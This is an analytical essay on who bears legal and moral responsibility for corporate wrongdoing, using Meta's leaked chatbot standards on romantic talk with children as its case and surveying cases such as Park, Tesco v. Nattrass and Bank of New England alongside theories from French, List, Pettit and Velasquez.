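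John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 shops, 16 warehouses and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about signs of rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found a similar infestation in a Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Park did not believe he could do anything more constructive. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. A jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

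The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975) and stated the test more precisely. Prosecutors must prove that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They need not prove that he knew about it. An officer who argues in his defence that he was powerless must produce some evidence, but the prosecution still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The majority remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might well be able to prevent elementary sanitary violations in 16 warehouses.

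It is debatable whether this is liability without fault. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, thought the majority had described a form of negligence, and he agreed with that standard. He objected that the trial judge had not explained it to the jurors and had in effect told them to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. But the majority also demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which is more than ordinary care. An officer who hires good inspectors and reads their reports but is unlucky might not be negligent in the usual sense, yet could still be guilty if he had the power to prevent the violation.

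The doctrine is narrow. As Slabe notes, the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. When Park stood trial, a first offence carried at most a year in prison or a $1,000 fine. Even so, in 2015 a judge sentenced Austin DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an Iowa egg business, to three months each in prison after a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, and one of the two judges in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent.

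These cases are a useful model for the chatbot standards, although they would not let a prosecutor charge a Meta executive, because the food and drug law does not cover romantic talk. Nobody at Meta could check every reply its chatbots send, just as Park could not inspect every shop. But a chief executive can make sure that a competent person reads every rule about children, a task more like keeping rats out of 16 warehouses.

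In *Park*, the 1970 letter about Philadelphia also counted against Park over Baltimore, because almost the same people were in charge of sanitation in both places and the letter showed that he could not rely on them. By the same reasoning, the objections that Meta's safety staff raised about AI companions in early 2024 would also be a warning about the written standards if the same people and procedures had produced both. The public evidence does not establish that they did.

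### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis of 2008, many senior British bankers said they had not known what was going wrong below them. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Anyone taking a top job in a bank needs a regulator's approval and must have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator looks up who was responsible for that part of the business. That manager is guilty of misconduct if they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take those steps. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on managers, but dropped the idea in 2016. The penalties are mainly fines and bans from the industry.

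The regime covers almost 50,000 firms but has led to few punishments. According to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator, had opened 34 investigations by September 2020. It had closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. Later figures obtained by the law firm HSF Kramer show 12 new cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one between January and October 2024.

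GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, was fined about £642,000 in 2018. Staley had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter, so he was answering for his own conduct and not for a badly run department. Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, was also answering for his own conduct. Saunders explains in *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* that the FCA concluded he had negligently failed to tell it about three matters.

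A better example of responsibility for a role is Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Bank of England's regulatory arm fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 for not doing enough to check a supplier's assurance that it was ready. His position was much like that of a launch manager who relies on a completed checklist.

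The low numbers could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find these cases hard to prove, but the figures don't show which. Part of the recent fall probably reflects a choice by the FCA, whose joint head of enforcement spoke in 2024 of "streamlining our caseload". The decline extends beyond cases against senior managers. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026) shows that the FCA closed 81 enforcement cases of all kinds in 2024/25 and 36 the following year.

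The rules are also getting lighter. Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) reports that the FCA confirmed a package of reforms in April. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) says that a bill before the House of Lords that summer would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from statute. The FCA has also been considering how senior managers can meet their responsibilities when their firms use AI.

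Under a similar regime for AI companies, Meta would have had to answer some of Senator Markey's questions in advance. It would have had to name the person responsible for how its chatbots treat children, and a regulator could have asked that person what they did to prevent the passage. Reasonable steps would not have taken long, since searching a 200-page document for the word "child" takes a minute and reading the results takes perhaps an afternoon.

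### The named individual for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies the idea to AI more directly. It requires a company to take general responsibility for keeping each authorised self-driving vehicle safe and legal on the road. Regulations may also require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government.

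If the company provides false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide required information, both the company and the nominee commit an offence. The maximum penalty for an individual is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. This aggravated offence applies to anyone who has committed the basic one, so it appears to cover nominees too.

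Nominees have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company has a similar defence, but a court must ignore the company's defence when deciding whether the nominee is guilty. A company with excellent checking procedures might therefore escape conviction while a nominee who signed without following them does not.

These rules are not yet in force. The official text, current to 11 June 2026, marks all of the Act's first part, which contains them, as prospective. The part on permits for passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. No court has yet had to decide what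 counts as due diligence by a nominee.

The nominee is responsible for whether the information is true, not for how the car drives. Suppose a chatbot company had to nominate someone on the same terms. If it told a regulator that its chatbots reliably followed its child-safety policy when its own tests showed them breaking it most of the time, the nominee would be in serious legal trouble. If it truthfully reported that its rules allowed sensual talk with children, the nominee would have committed no offence, though the regulator would at least know about the rule and could act on it.

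### What directors owe

Directors owe a different kind of duty to the company. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, they must set up a system for learning about serious problems and respond to what they learn. According to Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, directors are essentially safe from liability unless they "utterly" failed to implement controls or "consciously" failed to monitor them. No court has yet tested how this applies to AI.

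Delaware's courts have become somewhat stricter about risks central to a business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), they let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. By analogy, the board of a company that makes chatbots for the public should probably receive regular reports of harm to users. Officers of Delaware companies have oversight duties too, not only directors.

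Directors also may not ignore red flags. Petrin quotes the Harvard law professor John Coates, who asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do after a jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive platforms that harmed a young user. Petrin thinks that successful lawsuits over a harm put managers on notice of it. For Meta's directors, the Reuters report of August 2025 was a red flag about the chatbot standards. Before the report, a director could more plausibly say that nobody had told the board.

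In a 2026 case that Petrin discusses, the Federal Court of Australia said that directors cannot rely on an inability to cope with the volume of information they receive. The court was open to directors using AI to help them through board papers, but not as a substitute for reading and questioning them. This does not oblige every director to read a 200-page chatbot manual, but somebody should have told the directors that it contained rules about romance and children.

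These duties are a poor remedy for the victims. When shareholders sue directors for bad oversight, they normally do so on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to, say, a child harmed by its chatbot. The duty of oversight is also mainly about keeping the company within the law, so a board that knowingly allows something cruel but legal may well avoid liability.

### Four positions at Meta

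Of these rules, only the duty of oversight applied to Meta's chatbot standards. The table shows how people in four positions would fare if all the rules applied.

| Position | *Park* test | Reasonable steps | Named individual | Duty of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Had the power to prevent or correct the passage | Depends on the review process and his response to warnings | Liable if nominated, or if he connived in false information | Yes, as director and officer |
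| Head of generative AI | Probably had power over the standards | The likeliest person to answer for the passage | A natural choice | Probably, within that area |
| Chief ethicist | Liable only with the power to block or correct it | Depends on the written responsibilities | Possible, with consent | Only if senior enough to be an officer |
| Engineer | Almost certainly lacked the authority | Not a senior manager | Unlikely | No |

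Mark Zuckerberg is in the weakest position under the *Park* test, because he could not plausibly claim that he was powerless over a Meta document. He would fare better under the reasonable-steps test if he had set up a sensible review and had no reason to doubt it. The head of generative AI has a mixed case. If Zuckerberg had already decided against parental controls, as an employee's message suggests, the generative AI group's leaders could claim they were powerless over the controls, but not over the standards unless he had decided those too.

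The engineer is held least responsible under all four, which is mostly fair. Frankfurter's "responsible share" is vague enough to include junior staff, but *Park* narrows it to people with authority. An engineer who understood the passage and trained the model on it is still to blame as an individual, though not as an office-holder.

### Signing without the power to block

Managers have long held that responsibility should match authority, an idea the French industrialist Henri Fayol included in his principles of management in 1916. It is unfair to blame people for decisions they could not influence, and dangerous to let people make decisions they will never answer for. Meta's chief ethicist is a good test case for the principle, because the standards record the ethicist's approval but the public does not know what would have happened if the ethicist had refused.

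If a refusal would have stopped the document, the ethicist shares responsibility for the passage with the people who drafted it.

But perhaps the ethicist could only comment, and the product leaders were free to go ahead anyway. Someone who can't block a rule can still read it, object to it in writing and withhold their signature, and the ethicist should answer for how they used these powers. A crude version of the matching principle would excuse the ethicist completely because they couldn't block the rule, which seems wrong.

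A British banking case supports this. Steven Smith was in charge of anti-money-laundering controls at the UK arm of Sonali Bank. Internal auditors warned that the controls were weak, but he assured the board that they were working well. In 2016 the FCA fined him £17,900 and banned him from such jobs. The people who could change the bank were relying on what Smith told them, whatever power he had to change it himself. By the same reasoning, an ethicist who read the passage and objected but was overruled has done the job, and whoever overruled the ethicist becomes responsible for keeping the passage.

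In the worst arrangement, the company gives the ethicist 200 pages to review on Thursday, wants a signature by Friday and will launch the product even if the ethicist refuses. The ethicist is still at fault for signing, because colleagues may take the signature as proof that somebody checked. The person who designed the job is more at fault, because the job's main effect is to make the product look reviewed. A company could make such signatures less misleading by recording beside each one which pages the reviewer read and what happens if they refuse to sign.

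So the principle holds in amended form. People should answer for what they could have done with the authority they had, including the authority to warn.

### Objections

Murphy's complaint that guilt is personal remains the most serious objection to punishing someone for their position. The majority in *Park* replied that executives take these jobs voluntarily and that the public has a right to expect vigilance from them. This justifies demanding a great deal of executives, but not punishing one who did everything the job demanded. A $50 fine without fault is tolerable because it is close to a regulatory charge, but three months in prison without fault is not. Slabe, who worked as a policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there. A company's officers can go to prison for up to 25 years under these offences, but only where negligence causes a death.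 Requiring negligence for a prison sentence seems better. An executive whose chatbot flirts with children could fairly lose a bonus without proof of carelessness, but should not go to prison without it.

Companies may also hire people to take the blame. When the criminologist John Braithwaite studied the pharmaceutical industry in the 1980s, some executives told him that their companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Someone who accepted the risk for a while could expect a safer vice-presidency later. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with this problem only partly. A nominee must consent to the role, but a company can get that consent by paying a large enough salary. A more useful provision makes senior managers guilty as well if they consent to the offence or connive in it, so nominating one person does not protect the others. Britain's financial regulators can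 refuse to approve a candidate who is plainly unfit for the job.

Job titles do not always show who holds power. A founder may control most of a company's votes without holding any office, and a trusted adviser may informally settle a question that the responsible executive then signs off. The Act therefore defines a senior manager by what the person does, as someone who "plays a significant role" in decisions about how the company manages or organises its activities. British company law similarly recognises shadow directors, people whose instructions a board usually follows. These definitions are sensible, but they lose part of the advantage of role-based accounts, because investigators again need messages, minutes and witnesses to prove who made the decisions.

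When liability depends on what executives knew, they have a reason to avoid learning the details. *Park* and the reasonable-steps test largely remove this incentive, because neither requires proof that the executive knew of the violation. But they give managers a reason to commission reviews, keep minutes and send reminders mainly to have something to show a regulator. The Delaware test is more vulnerable to this than the British one, because a board that has set up even a poor system has not "utterly" failed. Regulators can reduce the problem by asking what a manager changed after reading a report.

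Petrin's more fundamental doubt is that, as AI systems become more capable, companies may leave more decisions to them and managers' own contributions may matter less. Petrin would therefore reduce personal liability and make the company itself owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake. Managers would mainly make sure that suitable systems and controls are in place. This is reasonable for harms that no manager could have anticipated. It is less convincing for a rule that staff wrote in plain English and several departments approved, because any of the managers responsible could have read it and asked for a change.

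## Whether a company can itself be to blame

A legislature can impose a duty on a company just by passing a law. It is less clear that the company is to blame when it breaks the duty, because we normally blame only those who understood what they were doing and could have acted differently. People who say that Meta was wrong to let its chatbots flirt with children may only mean that certain people at Meta were wrong. Some philosophers think the company itself can also do wrong, perhaps even when nobody who works there has.

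### French's decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French made an influential case for this view in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). He argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organizational chart that sets out positions and lines of authority, and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. These rules include its basic policies. When a decision goes through the right positions and fits the policies, French thinks we can truthfully redescribe what several people did as something the company did for its own reasons. The rules of chess similarly let us describe moving a piece of wood as giving check.

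French's example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. Each executive might have had private motives for such a decision, but the company's reason would be the one its policies supplied. Suppose a lawyer approves a chatbot rule because she wants to go home, an engineer because it is easy to implement, and a manager to please his boss. If the proposal they approved justified the rule as a way to increase usage, and increasing usage is an established aim of the company, French could say that the company intended to increase usage through the rule, even though none of the three people did.

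The philosopher John Danley objected that a company's formal structure often does not reflect how its people make decisions. A chief executive may settle a question in a corridor conversation, and a committee may meet a week later to agree. If we go by the organization chart, we credit the committee with a decision it didn't really make. But once we revise the chart to include such informal decisions, the company's intention starts to look very much like the chief executive's.

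Even if French is right that companies can have intentions, that is not enough to make them blameworthy. A cat intends to catch a bird, and we don't morally blame the cat.

### Group agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it has beliefs and aims and can act on its aims based on its beliefs. A group can be an agent if its procedures produce a reasonably consistent set of beliefs and aims, correct them when they conflict, and get members to act on them. A company has such procedures, unlike people waiting at a bus stop.

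For an agent to be a fitting target of blame, Pettit requires three more things:

1. It faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options morally.
3. It has the control needed to choose between them.

The third condition is the hardest for a company to meet, because whatever a company does, some employee does. Pettit replies with an analogy to water boiling in a sealed flask until the flask cracks. One particular molecule may have struck the weak spot, but if it had missed, another would soon have hit it, so the boiling also explains the crack. Likewise, a particular engineer may train a chatbot on a bad rule, but if that engineer had refused, the company would have given the job to someone else. The company controls the result by arranging for somebody to produce it. This doesn't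 excuse the engineer, and Pettit thinks both the engineer and the company can be to blame.

Pettit later gave a shorter argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*: conversable agents are fit to be held responsible, and companies are conversable agents, so companies are fit to be held responsible. A conversable agent is, roughly, one that other people can address and reason with, and whose word they can rely on. A company speaks through people it has authorised. When Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told a reporter that conversations of this kind with children should never have been allowed, he was speaking for Meta, and people could reasonably hold Meta to what he said.

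### A launch committee

List and Pettit argue that a company's view is more than a summary of its members' views, mainly on the basis of a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. If it were just a summary, there would be little point in blaming the company as well as its members.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara decide whether their company launches a chatbot. They agree to launch it unless serious harm is likely and the safeguards are inadequate. Ana thinks both are true. Ben thinks serious harm is likely but the safeguards are adequate. Cara thinks the safeguards are inadequate but serious harm is unlikely.

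| | Is serious harm likely? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Under the committee's own test, the first two mean that it must hold the chatbot back, but the third is to launch it.

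A better voting method would not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions depend on one another in this way, no method can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give each member equal weight, apply the same rule to every question, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A group has to drop at least one of these requirements, and it often does so by letting the answers to some questions settle the others.

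The company's view therefore depends on its procedure. If the committee votes only on the launch, the company launches and has no official view about harm or safeguards. If the committee votes on harm and safeguards and lets those results decide whether to launch, the company holds the chatbot back, although two of the committee's three members wanted to launch. If the committee votes on all three questions and records the results, the company launches the chatbot despite having officially concluded that it is likely to do serious harm and has inadequate safeguards.

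A person who did that would be reckless. The company is less obviously reckless, because nobody who voted to launch believed both things. But the minutes record the official results of a procedure the company chose. Much depends on whether the company normally catches contradictions like this. If it does and ignored this one, calling it reckless seems fair. If it has no way of catching them, it barely meets List and Pettit's definition of an agent, and it makes more sense to blame the people who set up the committee.

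Ana voted against the launch, so she is not to blame for it unless she saw that the results conflicted and kept quiet. Ben is not to blame if he had good reason to trust the safeguards, but he is negligent if he never read the report on them. The same goes for Cara and her estimate of the harm. If Ben and Cara were both careful, it seems nobody is to blame for the launch except perhaps the company.

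That can change once somebody reads out the results. Ben then learns that both his colleagues consider the safeguards inadequate, and Cara learns that both of hers expect serious harm. Each now has new evidence against the belief their vote depended on. All three can also see that the launch fails their own test. If they go ahead without discussing it further, they are all at fault, though Ana is less so because she has already opposed the launch. The company is most likely to be solely to blame when members vote on separate forms and nobody compares them.

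A stricter rule can produce a consistent company view that most of its members reject. Suppose another company launches a product only if harm is unlikely and the safeguards are adequate. Its reviewers vote on each point separately, and the company launches if both pass. Dev accepts both points, Ella accepts only that harm is unlikely, and Farid accepts only that the safeguards are adequate. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company launches, even though Ella and Farid both think it shouldn't. An approval form with a separate box for each topic can work this way. This example supports List and Pettit better than the first example, because the company has a coherent view and acts on it.

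### Companies act only through people

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. In his view, a person is responsible for an act when they carry out their own intention with their own body. A company has no body, so its employees carry out whatever it supposedly intends, and the responsibility is theirs.

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs and intentions. They argue that a company still has an excuse for a bad act if the people who brought it about are to blame, because the company could only do what those people directed. They compare the company to someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered to make him commit a crime.

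This comparison is weak. The neuroscientist is an outsider who overrides how the victim makes decisions, whereas employees doing their jobs are how the company makes decisions. Their example of a mole in the oil company BP is closer to the neuroscientist. A foreign official plants the mole, who causes a spill that has nothing to do with BP's policies. BP is clearly not to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez think defenders of corporate blame cannot explain why, but French can, because the mole's act did not go through BP's decision structure or fit its policies.

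They are right that a bad intention has to cause the harm in the right way. In their example, a mafia boss plans to murder a man at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler he is holding fires a real gun, thinking it is a toy, and kills the man. The boss wanted the man dead but did not murder him. Similarly, a company might want its chatbot to flirt, but the chatbot might do so for an unrelated reason, such as the text it learned from. A behaviour policy can connect the company's intention to the flirting if investigators can show that raters followed the policy and that the model learned from their ratings.

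Bhargava and Velasquez also object that theories of corporate blame leave no room for excuses. They ask for a case in which a company has an excuse for a bad act that its members' own views do not fully explain. The company that employs Dev, Ella and Farid would be such a case if Dev and Farid trusted the safeguards because an outside laboratory had forged the safety tests well enough to fool a careful reader. The company would still have launched on a view that most of its reviewers rejected, but it would have the excuse that the laboratory deceived it. Pettit's conditions also allow for excuses, because an agent may meet the second or third only partly.

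Companies do not feel guilt, and some philosophers think that only something capable of guilt can be to blame. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in 2017 that a company can have states that play the same role as guilt. It can recognise that it acted wrongly, treat this as a reason to change, and make amends. That seems enough to justify demanding an explanation or a reform from a company. But blame is partly meant to hurt, and as Bhargava and Velasquez observe, when we punish a company, the people who suffer are usually its shareholders. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot may not care much for the company's apology unless somebody there is actually sorry. I think companies can therefore be to blame only in a weaker sense than people can.

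### Hiding the guilty and punishing the innocent

Velasquez also fears that if we blame organizations, the individuals who carried out the wrong will never face justice, and others will have little reason to behave better. This conflicts with Bhargava and Velasquez's reply to Pettit. Pettit argues that when nobody in a group is to blame for what the group did, we should hold the group responsible, or there will be a shortfall of responsibility. They reply that a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility to assign. That is a good reply, but it also means that blaming a company need not reduce the blame its staff deserve. Volkswagen's guilty plea in the United States, for example, did not stop a German court from convicting four of its former managers. The danger is practical, because prosecutors who have a guilty plea and a large fine may lose interest in individuals.

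Pettit also argues that if nobody could blame companies, people would have an incentive to set one up to do harm and arrange things so that none of them was fully responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that those people would be to blame for setting it up. Their reply deals with founders who have bad aims, but not with a harmful procedure that developed over ten years without anyone intending it.

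The objection that punishing a company hurts innocent people is more serious. A company's cleaners have no say over its chatbot's rules, but they may lose their jobs if the fine is large enough. Ortutay (2026) reported in *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* that states suing Meta over harm to children were seeking penalties that could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, almost the value of all the company's shares. A penalty that large would also hurt shareholders, many of whom have probably never heard of the employees who made the decisions.

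Pettit sees an advantage in this, because shareholders who may lose money have a reason to put checks on the board and the managers. The legal scholar John Hasnas accepts that the threat works, but points out that collective punishment generally works and is still unjust. Shareholders can't complain much, since they chose to share in the company's profits and can lose only what they invested. Cleaners have a much better complaint, but it is about the punishment, and a court that thinks a company is to blame could order it to change its rules instead of fining it heavily.

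The law can hold companies criminally responsible even though philosophers have not settled whether a company can itself be to blame. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, attributes this responsibility to "crime-preventive pragmatism" rather than consistent theory. He thinks its main goals are to get redress for victims and to give companies a strong reason to obey the law, neither of which requires a company to have a mind.

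Finally, Velasquez worries that people who regard a company as a person will start to sacrifice its members for the company's good. List and Pettit don't think this follows. They accept that companies can be agents but deny that this gives them the same rights as human beings.

### From companies to robots

Several legal scholars have cited the liability of companies to argue that robots could be responsible too. Lawrence Solum noted in 1992 that companies face criminal liability although they are not human. Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2013 that if the law can punish companies, it would be unreasonable to treat AI systems differently, because AI systems imitate human attributes much better than companies do.

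Bhargava and Velasquez reject this inference because most of the arguments about blaming companies depend on the fact that a company, unlike a robot, consists of people and acts through them. For example, punishing a company may lead its shareholders to supervise the managers, but a robot is not made up of shareholders and managers. Even the objections to corporate punishment do not apply to robots, since a robot has no innocent members, such as cleaners, whom the punishment would harm.

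In one example, a racist programmer writes a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern, and the program keeps doing so after the programmer abandons these beliefs. A racist group is said to be different, because if all its members abandoned their racism, they would begin to remove its racist policies. This is a little optimistic about companies, where a bad rule can survive for years because nobody rereads it. Still, a company has people in it who can reread the rule, while the mortgage program does not.

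They leave open whether robots can be responsible and argue only that the example of companies cannot establish that they are. Weigend reaches a similar view of today's robots. A company can make decisions through bodies such as its board, and its managers can respond to the threat of punishment, compensate victims and improve how it operates. These robots can do none of this, although engineers may be able to retrain them.

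Pettit's three conditions do not require an agent to consist of people, so an AI system that could judge options morally and act on its judgment might meet them. Someone who believes robots can be responsible could therefore use his test, but would have to show that a particular robot passes it, since the fact that companies pass does not show that a robot would.

The European Parliament raised the possibility of legal personhood for robots in 2017. According to Weigend, the European Commission left the idea out of its 2021 proposal for an AI law and relied mainly on regulating the sale of AI systems and holding manufacturers and users responsible. The Commission's choice was sensible, at least for chatbots. If Meta's chatbot could be held legally responsible for a sensual reply, Meta could blame the chatbot, which has no money to compensate a victim.

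### Is a written policy evidence of what a company intends?

If companies have intentions, a written behaviour policy looks like a good place to find them. Meta's chatbot standards seem to fit French's account unusually well, because several departments approved the document and its purpose was to set policy.

Meta denies that the passage on children was policy. According to The Verge's *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*, Stone distinguished the company's policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which teams grappled with hypothetical cases, but he did not explain who had added the notes in question. In TechCrunch's *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*, he also blamed incorrect notes and annotations in the underlying document.

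French's theory gives this reply some support. If a note contradicts the company's basic policies, it arguably expresses its writer's view and not the company's. But a company with good official policies could use this argument to disown almost any embarrassing document.

Stone has made similar replies about other documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a 2025 investigation into fraudulent adverts on Meta's platforms. According to one internal document, Meta's leaders decided to act against the adverts only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was the company's policy. Under another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge had written,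 "We have specific revenue guardrails." If staff treated the figure as a limit, it was the company's policy in practice, even if it came from a projection.

The same test should apply to the chatbot standards. If raters approved sensual replies to children because of the passage, then the passage was the working rule, even if another document prohibited such replies. The standards were meant for the people who built and trained the chatbots, so some of them probably used the document. But there is no public evidence that anyone applied this passage. Full answers to the questions from Senator Markey's office would be better evidence of the company's intention than the wording.

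Still, the careful wording makes it less likely that this was a stray note. TechCrunch reports that, besides giving worked examples, the document explained why it classed sample replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and separately ruled out describing sexual actions to a child in role-play. The New Mexico messages about Zuckerberg add only weak support because they concern a different decision.

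Perhaps Meta had both a policy against sexualising children and a rule that permitted some of it, much like the committee whose minutes contradict its decision. Stone's reply would also help to show that Meta meets Pettit's conditions. Whether a chatbot may talk sensually to a child is a morally significant choice, and the policy Stone cites is evidence that the company could judge it correctly. Meta also removed the passage the month Reuters asked about it, so it had control. On Pettit's account, the company is a fitting target of blame for the passage unless it has an excuse. Stone offers one by calling the passage "erroneous", but a mistake excuses a company only if reasonable care would not have caught it, and several departments had approved this document.

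The passage that allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people is better evidence of corporate intention, at least an intention to permit. Meta kept the passage after Reuters pointed it out, and had no comment on it. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz she was puzzled that the company would allow this. She distinguished a platform that lets a user post troubling material from one that produces the material itself. Meta can less plausibly disown a paragraph that its own chatbot writes under a rule it chose to keep than a social network can disown the views of its users.

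## Making a company guilty through its people

Courts were punishing companies for crimes long before Peter French argued that a company could be a moral person. They did it mainly by *attribution*, a legal rule that treats a person's act or state of mind as the company's. The court looks for a guilty person who works there, rather than a mind in the company itself, and decides whether that person's guilt counts as the company's. American courts accept the guilt of almost any employee. English courts traditionally required the guilty person to be near the top of the company, and Parliament did not relax that requirement for all crimes until June 2026.

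### Almost any employee

In the spring of 1904, the published price for sending sugar by rail from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Traffic managers at the New York Central railroad agreed to refund five cents of it to keep a Detroit dealer from sending its sugar by water. Federal law forbade such refunds. A jury convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, on six counts. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 per count and the company $18,000 per count, for a company total of $108,000.

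In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for its employees' acts. The railroad had objected that fining a company punishes innocent shareholders for what the guilty did. The justices thought the government could not control interstate trade if the companies that carried out most of it were immune from punishment. The statute in the case expressly treated an employee's acts on the job as the railroad's own, but federal courts later applied the same principle to crimes in general. Lawyers call it *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

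To convict a company, prosecutors now have to prove that an employee or other agent committed the crime, did so in the course of the job, and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior and may have disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions. His superiors had told him not to do this, and he said he had acted out of personal anger. An appeals court upheld the company's conviction anyway.

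This rule covers many behaviour policies, because relatively junior people often write them. It is also harsh, because a company of 50,000 people can be guilty of a crime that one of them committed, even if the others did everything they could to prevent it. American law mostly relies on prosecutors not to charge such companies.

### Somebody near the top

In the leading English case, a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the cheaper packets ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, the manager failed to notice, and a customer had to pay a shilling more than the advertised price. The law gave Tesco a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco argued that it had a good system of supervision and that the other person was its own shop manager.

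The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971) that only the people who direct a company act as the company itself. These are the board, the managing director, and anyone to whom the board has handed full control over part of the business. The manager of one shop among hundreds did not count, because he only carried out instructions. Lawyers call this rule the *identification doctrine*, because the court identifies the company with its "directing mind and will".

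The offence in the Tesco case did not require a guilty mind, but judges made the doctrine the usual test for crimes that require one. In 2011, the Court of Appeal described the conventional approach as finding a company guilty only if its controlling officers did the forbidden act with the guilty intention.

The decision was unpopular from the start. Six weeks later, the MP Charles Fletcher-Cooke complained in the House of Commons that nobody had expected a large company "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Nicholas Ridley, replied that the decision had not significantly weakened the law and that he planned to do nothing.

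Later cases made the test look even narrower. In 2018 the High Court refused to reinstate fraud charges against Barclays over the way the bank had raised money from Qatar during the financial crisis. Prosecutors relied on the alleged dishonesty of senior executives, including the chief executive. The court held that even he was not the bank's directing mind for this purpose, because the board had kept the final decision about the deals for itself. (Courts later acquitted the executives who stood trial.)

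Small companies are the easiest to convict under this doctrine. The owner of a firm with six employees probably makes the important decisions personally, so if the owner is guilty, the firm is too. In a large company, decisions are spread among managers too junior for their guilt to count as the company's and directors who know too little to be guilty themselves. Chambers (2026) notes that large companies could rely on this dispersal to frustrate prosecutors. For example, whoever drafted the passage on children in Meta's chatbot standards was almost certainly not a directing mind of the company, and there is no public evidence that anyone who qualified as one had read it.

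### Adding up what employees know

American courts have also dealt with companies whose employees each knew part of the truth. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals above that amount. Some employees knew about the withdrawals but not that the bank had to report them, while others knew the reporting rules but not about the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and the judge fined it $1.24 million.

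Under the *collective knowledge* doctrine, a company is treated as knowing what its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a jury instruction to this effect in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It reasoned that companies divide their work into small pieces and should not be able to plead ignorance because the knowledge was divided too.

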